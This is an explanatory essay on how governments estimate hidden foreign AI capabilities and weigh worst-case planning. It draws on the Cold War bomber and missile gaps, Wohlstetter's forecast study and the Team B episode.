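# How Governments Assess Undisclosed Foreign AI Capabilities, and Whether They Should Assume the Worst

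## How governments estimate what foreign AI developers do not disclose

Estimating foreign AI capability is a branch of intelligence work in which a government tries to judge what another country's AI developers have built, what it cost, and what they or their state intend to do with it. Most of the useful facts are held by companies that have reasons to keep them secret. A foreign developer may have a model stronger than any it has released, misstate how many chips and how much money it used to build a model, or secretly run its systems for an army or a security service.

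Governments have had the same difficulty estimating foreign bombers, missiles and germ weapons, which they have both overestimated and underestimated. AI adds a physical problem because a trained model is a file of numbers. A satellite can photograph a bomber on a runway, but it can photograph only the building where a model might be running.

In these estimates, a developer is opaque if it withholds its models, training inputs, test results or internal uses from outsiders. American companies can be opaque as well as Chinese ones. Beijing has to guess about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, much as Washington has to guess about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the American estimates are better documented in public, so most of the evidence on how governments make such estimates comes from American work on China.

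### Capability, intention and the worst case

A capability is something a system or a state can do, whether or not it means to, and an intention is a plan to use it. Intelligence agencies report on both. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), which publishes an *Annual Threat Assessment*, describes its task as warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". It assesses the two separately for Taiwan, judging that the Chinese army is probably making steady but uneven progress on the forces it would use to seize the island, and that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027.

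The separation is harder to keep with AI. A general model that finds software flaws for a company's own engineers can also find them for an attacker, so evidence of what the model can do is little help in determining its intended use.

Worst-case estimating and worst-case planning treat gaps in the evidence differently. Suppose analysts think there is one chance in ten that a Chinese company has a hidden model well ahead of its public ones. In worst-case estimating, they leave out that probability and tell ministers that the model exists, or write as if it does. In worst-case planning, they keep the probability and tell ministers that the model probably does not exist, but also what the country would need if it did. Both approaches can lead to the same purchases, but only worst-case planning leaves room to ask what happens if the fear is wrong. The usual warning against worst-case estimating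 is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when American officials prepared for Soviet rockets that mostly did not exist.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from testing models that a foreign developer has released. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has tested several of them. These tests let analysts estimate a capability lag, meaning how many months earlier the leading country had a model of equal measured ability. The Cipher Brief, an American national-security news site, reports two figures for China's lag in 2026, one of three to six months, which DeepSeek itself acknowledged, and one of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, puts the lag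 at around eight months.

These figures compare released models. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), and in August 2025 OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in the leading mathematics competition that it would not release for months. The true lag differs from the measured lag by the difference between the two countries' release delays. If the measured lag is seven months, and American developers hold their models back for five months and Chinese developers for two, the true lag is ten months. If the delays are reversed, it is four. Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

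Tests of commercial products also miss systems that a state builds for itself. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out that a hostile government could train a model of its own design on military, police or sensor data. They propose that governments build dangerous models at home, under guard, partly to learn what outward signs of such work intelligence collectors should look for.

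Chips and electricity use are easier to measure than models. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, comes from large buildings full of advanced chips, which draw power and give off heat. IFP lists satellite imagery, infrared sensing and accounts of the chip supply chain as ways to track them, and compares this to tracking fissile material. The comparison is only partly apt, because weapons-grade uranium has few innocent uses, whereas the same chips can run a chatbot or train a new model, and the two activities look much alike from orbit. Meters inside a data centre could help to distinguish them, but the owner would have to agree to their installation.

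Paper records of chips are also unreliable. The Cipher Brief reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had been delivered because Beijing was steering its firms towards domestic suppliers. An analyst who added up the approvals would have overestimated China's computing power. Counts that omit smuggled or rented chips underestimate it. Even a perfect count would not show how well the owner uses the chips. Zelikow and colleagues note that China can offset some weakness in computing through the way it organises its networks, its energy supply and its access to data.

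Analysts read technical papers, company filings, procurement notices and job advertisements, and track where staff move, which can reveal what neither tests nor satellites show. Sometimes they learn more about how a model is used than how capable it is. The Cipher Brief reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, has tied DeepSeek to the Chinese army's effort to modernise its medical services. But developers write most of these documents themselves, with investors, rivals and regulators in mind. DeepSeek's figure for its own lag, for example, is a self-report. Developers also disclose less than they did a few years ago, so a Chinese analyst of American AI has less to read. IFP notes that OpenAI published detailed information on the architecture, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and describes more recent disclosure by AI developers as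 minimal.

Spies can learn what a company deliberately hides by intercepting messages, using human sources or breaking into computer networks. Two incidents give some idea of how exposed such secrets are. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. But spies get only fragments, so they may hear a researcher's boast and miss the failed test that followed it. Targets can also plant false information. IFP urges American agencies to track and mislead the spies who go after American AI companies, and a Chinese intelligence service could do the same to American spies.

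The four kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so agreement among them should carry considerable weight. It should carry less when they rely on the same source, as when an outside estimate of a model's cost starts from the chip count that its developer published.

### Who makes the estimates

In the United States, the intelligence agencies collect secret information and write the estimates. The National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, prepared the 2026 threat assessment with all of them. CAISI, which tests models, is part of a civilian department, Commerce. Britain similarly places the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government has a process that links such testing with the security services. In December 2024, when CAISI and UK AISI were both still called the AI Safety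 Institute, Zelikow and colleagues thought that the British might be further along in sensitive security evaluations, and that governments generally lacked the technical teams to work out what an enemy could build.

Jay Clayton, who became US Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, has since October also led the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that President Trump set up to keep the country ahead in AI. The force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Holding both roles won't necessarily bias the intelligence agencies' estimates of foreign AI, but it gives him a stake in how alarming they are.

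US intelligence agencies write only briefly about Chinese AI in public. Their March 2026 assessment calls China the most capable competitor in AI and says it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It adds that China is driving adoption at scale with its talent, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, repeated the judgement to the House intelligence committee the day after the assessment's release (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The assessment gives AI far more space than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed, although the 2025 edition already included the 2030 aim.

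The key sentence ranks China's AI capability and describes its intention as an aim with a date. The agencies do not say how likely either claim is to be true, though outside experts dispute what China is aiming at. This omission is odd because elsewhere in the document they write that Chinese officials "probably" fear American missile defences and that rivals "almost certainly" will improve their missiles. They also estimate that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the United States now and that more than 16,000 will by 2035. On AI, they give no figure for China's lag, name no Chinese developer and do not discuss unreleased models. They may well do all of this in secret, since the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more in a classified setting. The public and Beijing have only the short version, which gives readers who already expect the worst no reason to change their minds.

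IFP set out its view of the gaps in a 2026 plan for managing the automation of AI research. It argues that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up fully with technical developments. On intelligence it writes in recommendations, and each implies something missing:

- The National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI should dedicate collectors to Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers, the laboratories' computer systems and the chip companies.
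- These collectors should work in one place, under common leadership and on shared computer systems.
- Analysts of Chinese technology in every relevant agency should have access to all the raw intercepts and human reporting on these targets, and private AI specialists should help them to interpret it.
- The agencies should "develop and operationalize" their own means of finding large concentrations of foreign computing power and of learning what it is for.

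The joint organisation is meant to warn when a Chinese development poses an imminent danger, someone is evading chip controls, or a developer is flouting a commitment on risk. IFP also proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official.

Outsiders cannot check how bad the gaps in American intelligence collection are because the collection is secret, and a think tank that wants more of it has little reason to play down the shortfall. Another of its complaints can be checked against public law. American AI companies have almost no duty to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, so Washington lacks full information about American models when it estimates the lag between them and foreign ones.

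### When preparing is worth its cost

Better collection would narrow the doubt without removing it, so governments need some way to act under it. A simple rule helps. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparing averts if the threat is real, and p the probability that it is real. The government pays C in every case and saves L with probability p. Preparing therefore pays on average when pL is greater than C, that is, when

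p > C/L

With C = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is 10%. These figures and all those that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured C or L for a hidden AI model. But the rule shows why worst-case planning can be sensible. A government that gives a hidden Chinese model a probability p of only 20% is still better off preparing, because it spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20.

So far the rival has done nothing. Suppose now that the threat is absent, but the other side sees the preparations, takes them for hostility and answers with steps that do harm R. The government still pays C for certain, and it suffers R with probability 1 − p. Preparing pays when pL > C + (1 − p)R, and collecting the terms in p gives

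p > (C + R)/(L + R)

With R = 50, the threshold is 60/150, or 40%. The same 20% estimate is now too low to justify preparing, because the government would save 20 on average and lose 50 (10 + 40). The threshold rises with R, from 25% at R = 20 to 55% at R = 100.

R represents the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. The American agencies use the term when discussing space. They write that making American satellites safer and more capable will pose a security dilemma to competitors and will probably push them towards new weapons and more aggressive strategies. They do not use the term for AI, but they describe a similar effect when they write that America's lead is driving other powers to build competitive AI ecosystems. They also describe Beijing as deeply suspicious of Washington's intentions and long convinced of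 a coordinated American effort to contain China, so R is unlikely to be small.

Worst-case estimating distorts this calculation by leaving out the rival's reaction. An analyst who reports the threat as certain sets p to 1, so the term (1 − p)R vanishes. Any preparation that costs less than the loss will then pass, even though nobody has argued that the rival will stay calm.

Preparations differ in how provocative they are. IFP favours measures that have low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves unlikely. Hardening computer networks is an example, since criminals attack them anyway. If a measure brings a side benefit B when the threat is absent, the threshold falls to (C − B)/(L − B), which is about 5% for B = 5 and zero once B equals C. Tighter chip controls, which IFP also recommends, seem more provocative because China can see them and respond. None of IFP's five tests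 for its proposals accounts for that response.

The rule also oversimplifies by assuming that a rival's response does harm only when the threat was absent. If the rival would respond whether or not the threat was real, the government bears R in both cases and the threshold becomes (C + R)/L, or 60% in the example. The rule also holds p fixed, but a frightened rival may build the system that the other side feared. Next year's estimate would then be higher, which would make this year's seem correct.

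The same calculation can be used to estimate the value of better intelligence. If p = 30% and R = 50, preparing loses 15 on average, so the government does better not to prepare. If it could learn for certain whether the threat was real, it would prepare only when it was, gaining 90 in three cases out of ten, or 27 on average. That is more than twice the cost of the preparations. Actual intelligence collection never provides certainty, so it would be worth less than 27.

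## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

Between 1955 and 1961 American intelligence agencies twice forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of weapons able to reach the United States, first bombers and then intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The supposed Soviet leads became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap. In late 1957 the agencies said the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1961 if it hurried, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers.

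The analysts had some reason to fear the worst. According to the CIA's official history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), Moscow tested an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts expected it, and a hydrogen bomb in 1953, nine months after the first American one. The analysts also had very little evidence. In 1953 their best photographs of the Soviet interior were German air force images from the Second World War, which covered nothing beyond the Urals.

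### From 28 aircraft to 500 missiles

On 13 July 1955, American attachés at Moscow's Aviation Day counted 28 of the new Bison jet bombers fly past in groups of ten, nine and nine. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and raised their forecasts. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the American agencies, projected that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. This account comes from a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprinted in the CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Many retellings add that the same planes circled back and flew past twice. According to Kaplan, analysts suggested this only years later, and nobody has confirmed it.

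The forecast relied more on estimates of production at the Fili plant in Moscow, which built all the Bisons, than on the display. Air Force analysts worked out the plant's floor space from captured German photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts. They applied a "learning curve", an American industry rule for how fast output grows with practice, and added a second plant that nobody had seen. This gave about 500 bombers, roughly the number the Soviet Union would need for a full attack according to American targeting studies.

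CIA economists found the Air Force's mistake by reading the tail numbers on Soviet Bison bombers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Fili plant was therefore building Bisons in batches of five rather than ten, as the Air Force had assumed, and producing about half as many as forecast. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

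The CIA's U-2 history contradicts another popular story, that a U-2 photographed some 30 Bisons at a single airfield in July 1956 and analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bomber bases. According to the history, the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, at a time when the Air Force was claiming that the Soviets had almost 100. This official account is probably more reliable because it draws on the records of the people who read the film.

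The argument about bombers ended when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, although analysts had not settled what was wrong with the forecast. The agencies dropped the large bomber figures, but Air Force analysts kept the number 500 and applied it to missiles. The estimate of late 1957 projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan finds no solid evidence for that estimate.

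That November President Eisenhower also received the Gaither report, from a panel he had asked to study fallout shelters. The panel went well beyond shelters and urged him to strengthen American missile forces and protect the bombers from surprise attack. The panel relied on Air Force estimates, and its members could not have known that the missile forecast took its number from a failed bomber forecast. Eisenhower kept the report secret and ignored most of it, but its conclusions leaked.

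### What Soviet industry could build and what it would build

The forecasts fell over the next four years but remained too high. The figures below are for deployed ICBMs and come mainly from *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). The last column gives the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Estimate | Date forecast | CIA or joint view | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
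|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of joint range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | low end of joint range | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | dissented | joint view | 4 in mid-1961 |

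The analysts' main mistake was to assume that Soviet industry would build as much as it could. Factory floor space and learning curves give an upper limit on production. To turn that limit into a forecast, analysts had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted, and they assumed it was the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Low Bison production should have made them doubt that assumption, but they concluded instead that Moscow had switched to missiles.

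By early 1960 the agencies had begun to correct this. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that they had switched from judging what the Soviets could do to judging what the Soviets intended to do. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing the same month by demanding to know why the basis for the estimates had changed, and his committee questioned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, harshly.

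The new measure was better, but the analysts had not fully given up the old one. They based the low end of the February 1960 forecast on the output of one missile plant and the high end on the output of two. They also had good reason to expect many missiles, because Moscow kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and a country that tests a weapon usually means to deploy it. But the SS-6 ran on supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long and needed a huge amount of support equipment. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. Parkinson and Potter call ignorance of that decision the major flaw in the February estimate.

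Analysts also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. Air Force analysts concluded that the searchers were missing the missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Searching cannot lower an estimate if analysts treat every failure to find missiles as evidence that they are well hidden.

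### Budgets, an election and a bluff

Each service's forecast supported its case for funding. The Air Force predicted the most Soviet bombers and missiles and wanted more of its own to match them. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted the fewest. Their numbers were the closest to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because their motive was obvious and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. An official who tried to correct for everyone's bias by choosing a middle figure would still have predicted far too many bombers and missiles.

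Contractors and politicians had interests too. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier went to see Dulles with his former boss, Senator Stuart Symington. Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, and he had heard that the Soviets were testing far more ICBMs than the CIA admitted. Dulles said there had been six tests, and a committee that investigated found no evidence of more. Lanphier still thought the count was too low, because the official forecast was that the Soviets would have 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, and Convair's experience suggested that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. This was just as good a reason to doubt the forecast, and over the following months Dulles and his staff accepted that the forecast was wrong.

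Symington and other Democrats attacked Eisenhower over the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to Kaplan, they had heard only the Air Force's estimates and knew nothing of the disagreements behind them. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, also did not know that some agencies expected the Soviets to have only 50 missiles. They tried to be cautious by testing their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250.

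Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in spring 1961 that the claim was a bluff. Khrushchev wanted to look strong while his missile force was practically nonexistent. His bluff may have made Washington more cautious, but it also gave the US Air Force a strong argument for a larger budget.

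### What the photographs could settle

The U-2 was much better at disproving the bomber gap than the missile gap, because bombers need long runways and the Americans knew where the main bases were. After the flights of July 1956, the White House felt able to refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers. However, the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions that finding no Bison bombers at nine bases did not by itself rule out production.

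Soviet missile sites could be almost anywhere near a railway, and the U-2 photographed only strips of the country. Suppose its pictures covered half of the places where a site might be and showed none. If there were 20 sites scattered at random, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. If there were only one site, the chance would be one in two. So partial coverage could be strong evidence against a large force but only weak evidence against a small one. But the calculation fails if the sites are clustered in areas the planes have not photographed. For a long time the U-2 had not reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, which turned out to be the only operational SS-6 base. Francis Gary Powers was on his way to photograph it when Soviet forces shot him down on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

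Corona, the first American spy satellite, supplied the missing coverage. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, although in less detail. Analysts identified two ICBM complexes in photographs from June and July 1961. The photographs were more persuasive because they agreed with other evidence, including Penkovsky's reports. Analysts had also worked out that a new missile, the SS-7, had exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, which weakened the assumption that Moscow was relying on the SS-6. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

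Analysts could count launch sites once Corona satellites had photographed enough Soviet territory, but the photographs could not show how many missiles Soviet leaders planned to build. The Air Force dissented from the September estimate partly because it still expected a much faster build-up.

### Why Eisenhower kept quiet

The overflights broke international law, and Eisenhower worried about how Americans would react. He told Dulles in July 1956 that Soviet protests were one thing, but that a loss of confidence among "our own people would be quite another". He forbade any mention of the project outside the executive branch. That November, when the CIA released lower Bison figures without explaining where they came from, some members of Congress suspected the White House of lowering the figures to hold down spending. Even within the CIA, many analysts who wrote about Soviet forces could not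 see the photographs.

In August 1958 Symington told Eisenhower in person that the intelligence was wrong. The president replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but he did not mention the U-2. He had reason to be confident, since he had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to review the old estimates and find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that it had rested on false assumptions about production, including the one about the second factory.

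Eisenhower had secret evidence that could have proved the bomber forecasts wrong, but his evidence on missiles was less conclusive. He had falling CIA estimates and photographs that showed no missile bases, and publishing them would have strengthened his case without proving it. The number of Soviet missiles was still in dispute when the loss of Powers's plane exposed the U-2 programme in 1960.

### The American build-up and the Soviet one

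The bomber force was large despite the refusal to buy the extra B-52s. The Air Force acquired almost 750 B-52s and more than 2,000 shorter-range B-47s in all, though it had ordered many of them before the scare. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, by Bird and Bird's count. The Air Force also dispersed its bombers and began keeping some in the air. It resisted the proposal to put them in hardened shelters, which would have weakened the case for buying more. The first American ICBM unit was in place in 1959, and by 1961 the missile gap was clearly in America's favour.

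Some of this would have happened anyway, since the United States was already developing an ICBM when Sputnik flew. But Johnson, who had sharply questioned the lower estimates in 1960, came to think much of it was waste. As president in 1967, he told a private gathering that satellite photographs had revealed that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

The American build-up may also have done harm by helping to prompt a Soviet one. Soviet launchers rose from 4 in mid-1961 to 38 a year later and 91 in mid-1963. An American estimate in the State Department's published records put the force at 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 in mid-1965. On one view, Moscow had been content with a bluff and a handful of missiles until the United States reacted to an imaginary Soviet lead by building a real lead of its own, and Soviet leaders had to catch up. If so, the security dilemma made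 the false forecast partly come true.

The timing gives some support to this view, but it fits about as well with another explanation, that Moscow skipped a bad missile, the SS-6, and waited for a better one. The SS-7 used fuel that could stay in the missile, and it needed far less support than the SS-6. It was ready for its first range test by October 1960, so Soviet engineers must have started work on it well before the American lead was plain. In 1961 Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles because its whole economy served the effort. American programmes may still have affected how many SS-7s Moscow ordered, or how quickly. Launcher counts alone are not enough to decide between the two explanations without records of what Soviet leaders said when they set the numbers.

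The figures also suggest that the threat was not entirely imaginary. In February 1960 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 250 to 350 launchers in mid-1962, and analysts later gave the same range for mid-1965. If the later estimate was right, the Soviets did build the feared force, about three years later than forecast. In 1976 critics accused the CIA of underestimating the buildup that followed.

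## Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission, 1976 and 1998

After the missile gap, American officials were wary of exaggerating Soviet strength, and by the 1970s some critics thought the officials had become too wary. Critics of the official estimates twice persuaded the government to let outsiders examine the secret evidence. In 1976, Team B studied Soviet nuclear forces, and in 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission studied the missiles that countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq might build.

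### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, supplied the numbers behind the complaint. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested a belief held by many opponents of new weapons, that the Pentagon always overestimated Soviet forces and so drove an arms race. He took long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the Defense Secretary's annual statements for 1962 to 1972 and compared the 51 he could check with the outcomes. Wohlstetter chose these over the intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and the Secretary used them to defend his budget. The Secretary had also said his high figures were above the highest intelligence estimates, so any bias should have been upward.

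Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and even the high figure exceeded it only nine times.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | High figure above real number | Average midpoint, as share of real number | The same, for new launchers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% | 47% |
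| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% | not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% | not given |

The last column is the most damaging. Forecasts of the total Soviet force included launchers that the Americans already knew were finished or under construction. Wohlstetter removed those and compared only the expected additions with the real ones. The Soviet Union had added about three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as forecast.

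He thought officials had overcorrected for the missile gap. They had also assumed that Soviet leaders, like many Americans, thought about 200 missiles were enough to destroy an enemy's cities and deter an attack. The Soviet force reached roughly that size in 1964 and 1965, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was no sign that Moscow wanted to match the American force. Within two years the Soviet Union had 570 ICBMs. When launcher construction paused, officials and commentators thought the build-up was ending, but winter weather or preparations for a new missile may have caused the pause.

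These figures are strong evidence against the claim that Washington always overestimated, but weaker evidence that it generally underestimated, because the 51 forecasts overlap. Most concern the same few years of Soviet building, so a single wrong judgement about Soviet aims could have made dozens of them wrong. Wohlstetter also started in 1962, just after the missile gap, and counted only missiles and bombers. Team B's own report lists overestimates from the same decade. The agencies had raised the possibility of large numbers of Soviet anti-missile interceptors, and had predicted "substantial numbers" of a medium-range missile, the SS-14, that Moscow never deployed.

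Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the estimates at the CIA, wrote in a chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that analysts almost never considered that Soviet plans might be partly a response to American ones. If he is right, this could explain some of Wohlstetter's results, because the United States built up its missile force quickly in the early 1960s, and forecasters who ignored the Soviet reaction would have expected too few Soviet missiles.

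Wohlstetter thought officials sometimes overestimated, sometimes underestimated and sometimes got it right, and he warned against responding to underestimates by erring on the high side.

### Three panels

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, shared the worry. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis", in which a second team works from the same evidence as the first and challenges its conclusions. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

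The experiment had three outside panels, which studied Soviet low-altitude air defences, ICBM accuracy and strategic objectives. The panels could see the classified data behind the agencies' annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The name Team B now usually refers to the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members included Daniel Graham, a retired general, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, then an official at the US arms control agency.

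Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says the organisers deliberately chose members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The members had at most twelve weeks and admitted that this hurt the quality of their work.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the procedure in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). It found the two technical panels the most rewarding, because both sides had listened and given ground. There was little give and take on objectives. The committee found that the agencies had sent relatively junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents, and that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome.

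### Reading aims from weapons

Team B had a reasonable complaint about the official estimates. Analysts had plenty of photographs and intercepted signals, from which they could learn about weapons but little about what Soviet leaders wanted. They filled the gap by assuming that those leaders thought like Americans, an error that Team B called "mirror-imaging". For instance, the analysts assumed, without offering evidence, that Moscow would like to move money from the army to consumers.

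Team B replaced these assumptions with its own reading of Russian history, Soviet military writing and Soviet weapons. It wrote that the "scope and vigor" of the Soviet programmes left little reasonable doubt that Moscow wanted as much superiority as it could get. It called civil defence an "unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine, and took hardened command posts as clear evidence that Moscow wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war.

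But the same preparations can serve different aims. American intelligence had found over 700 Soviet sites hardened against nuclear attack, about half of them for senior commanders. Leaders who planned to win a nuclear war would want such bunkers, and so would leaders who feared an American first strike and needed to survive it to retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst first thinks the two aims equally likely, and believes that leaders planning to win would build the bunkers with 90% probability and leaders seeking only to deter would build them with 60%. Finding the bunkers should then raise the probability that Moscow planned to win only from 50% to 60%. Team B never asked how likely the bunkers were if Moscow wanted only to deter.

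Team B also engaged in mirror-imaging itself when it considered the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The CIA thought the plane was mainly for use against Europe and China. Team B conceded that several facts supported this: few tanker aircraft, little practice in refuelling, short training flights and bases far from the Arctic. But it argued that the United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 bombers, which had a shorter range than the Backfire, and send them against the Soviet Union, so Moscow could do the same. Moscow could have done so, but American plans were poor evidence of what it intended.

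### How the claims turned out

Team B expected the Soviet Union to build "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235 that year. Reaching 500 would have required building almost 70 a year. The actual rate was about 30, which Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised in 1979 not to exceed.

The panel made a worse error of reasoning about anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines were safe only as long as the Soviet navy could not find them. According to the official estimate, the Soviets had "little potential" to find them within ten years. Team B knew that the Soviets were spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without listening for them, for example by their wakes or magnetic fields. It found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the Americans had missed.

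Air Force analysts had made the same mistake about missing missile sites in 1960. If the probability of a secret system is 20%, and American intelligence would miss such a system 30% of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower the probability to about 7% (0.06 divided by 0.86). Finding nothing could raise the probability only if that result were more likely when a system exists than when none does. The Soviet navy fitted some submarines with wake sensors, but no evidence has emerged that it could find American missile submarines across the open ocean. In the end, Team B claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was "not zero", which the official estimate had not denied.

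Missile accuracy mattered more to the public argument. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when Soviet ICBMs could destroy most American ones in their silos. A silo can survive a near miss, so the threat depended heavily on accuracy. By a standard formula, a warhead with an even chance of destroying a silo has only about a one-in-six chance if its typical miss distance doubles. Team B held that the agencies had underestimated Soviet progress in accuracy. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that the window never existed. The official estimate of 1975 had already warned of a possible "major threat" to American silos in the early 1980s, so Team B was pushing the agencies further in the wrong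 direction on this question.

The panel also misjudged the Soviet economy. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, after a source who had seen the 1970 military budget showed that the old figures were far too low. Team B took this as proof that the armed forces had almost first call on "a large and expanding GNP", and thought civilian needs were unlikely to restrain them in the foreseeable future. But the CIA had counted the weapons themselves separately, so the higher figure meant mainly that they cost more to make than it had thought. In 1983 the CIA revised its figures again, judging that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, after 4% to 5% a year in the previous decade, and that purchases of weapons had hardly grown at all. Spending was still very high, and the Soviet arsenal kept improving, but Team B had not expected a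 slowdown in the years before 1980 to 1983, when it had warned that the danger might peak.

### Pipes's defence

In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) defended the panel's view of Soviet doctrine. He pointed out that Soviet military journals, which the censors controlled, discussed how to win a nuclear war and ignored mutual assured destruction. This was the American theory that neither side would attack if both were sure to be destroyed. He thought a country that accepted the theory would not have spent so much on air defence and civil defence. He also argued that the newest Soviet missiles were so large and accurate that they "could have no other conceivable mission" than to destroy the American deterrent. In 2003 he said that Team B had asked only whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's, and that later evidence had fully shown it did.

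Pipes was largely right about doctrine. The political scientist Richard Betts has written that Soviet plans for fighting a war were clearly offensive and that almost nobody in the debate denied it. But how an army would fight is a separate question from whether its leaders want a war, and Betts saw much more evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war at nearly any cost. The 1976 report also covered much more than doctrine, including bomber numbers, submarine detection and the economy. Pipes's argument about the missiles depends on their having the accuracy that Podvig disputes.

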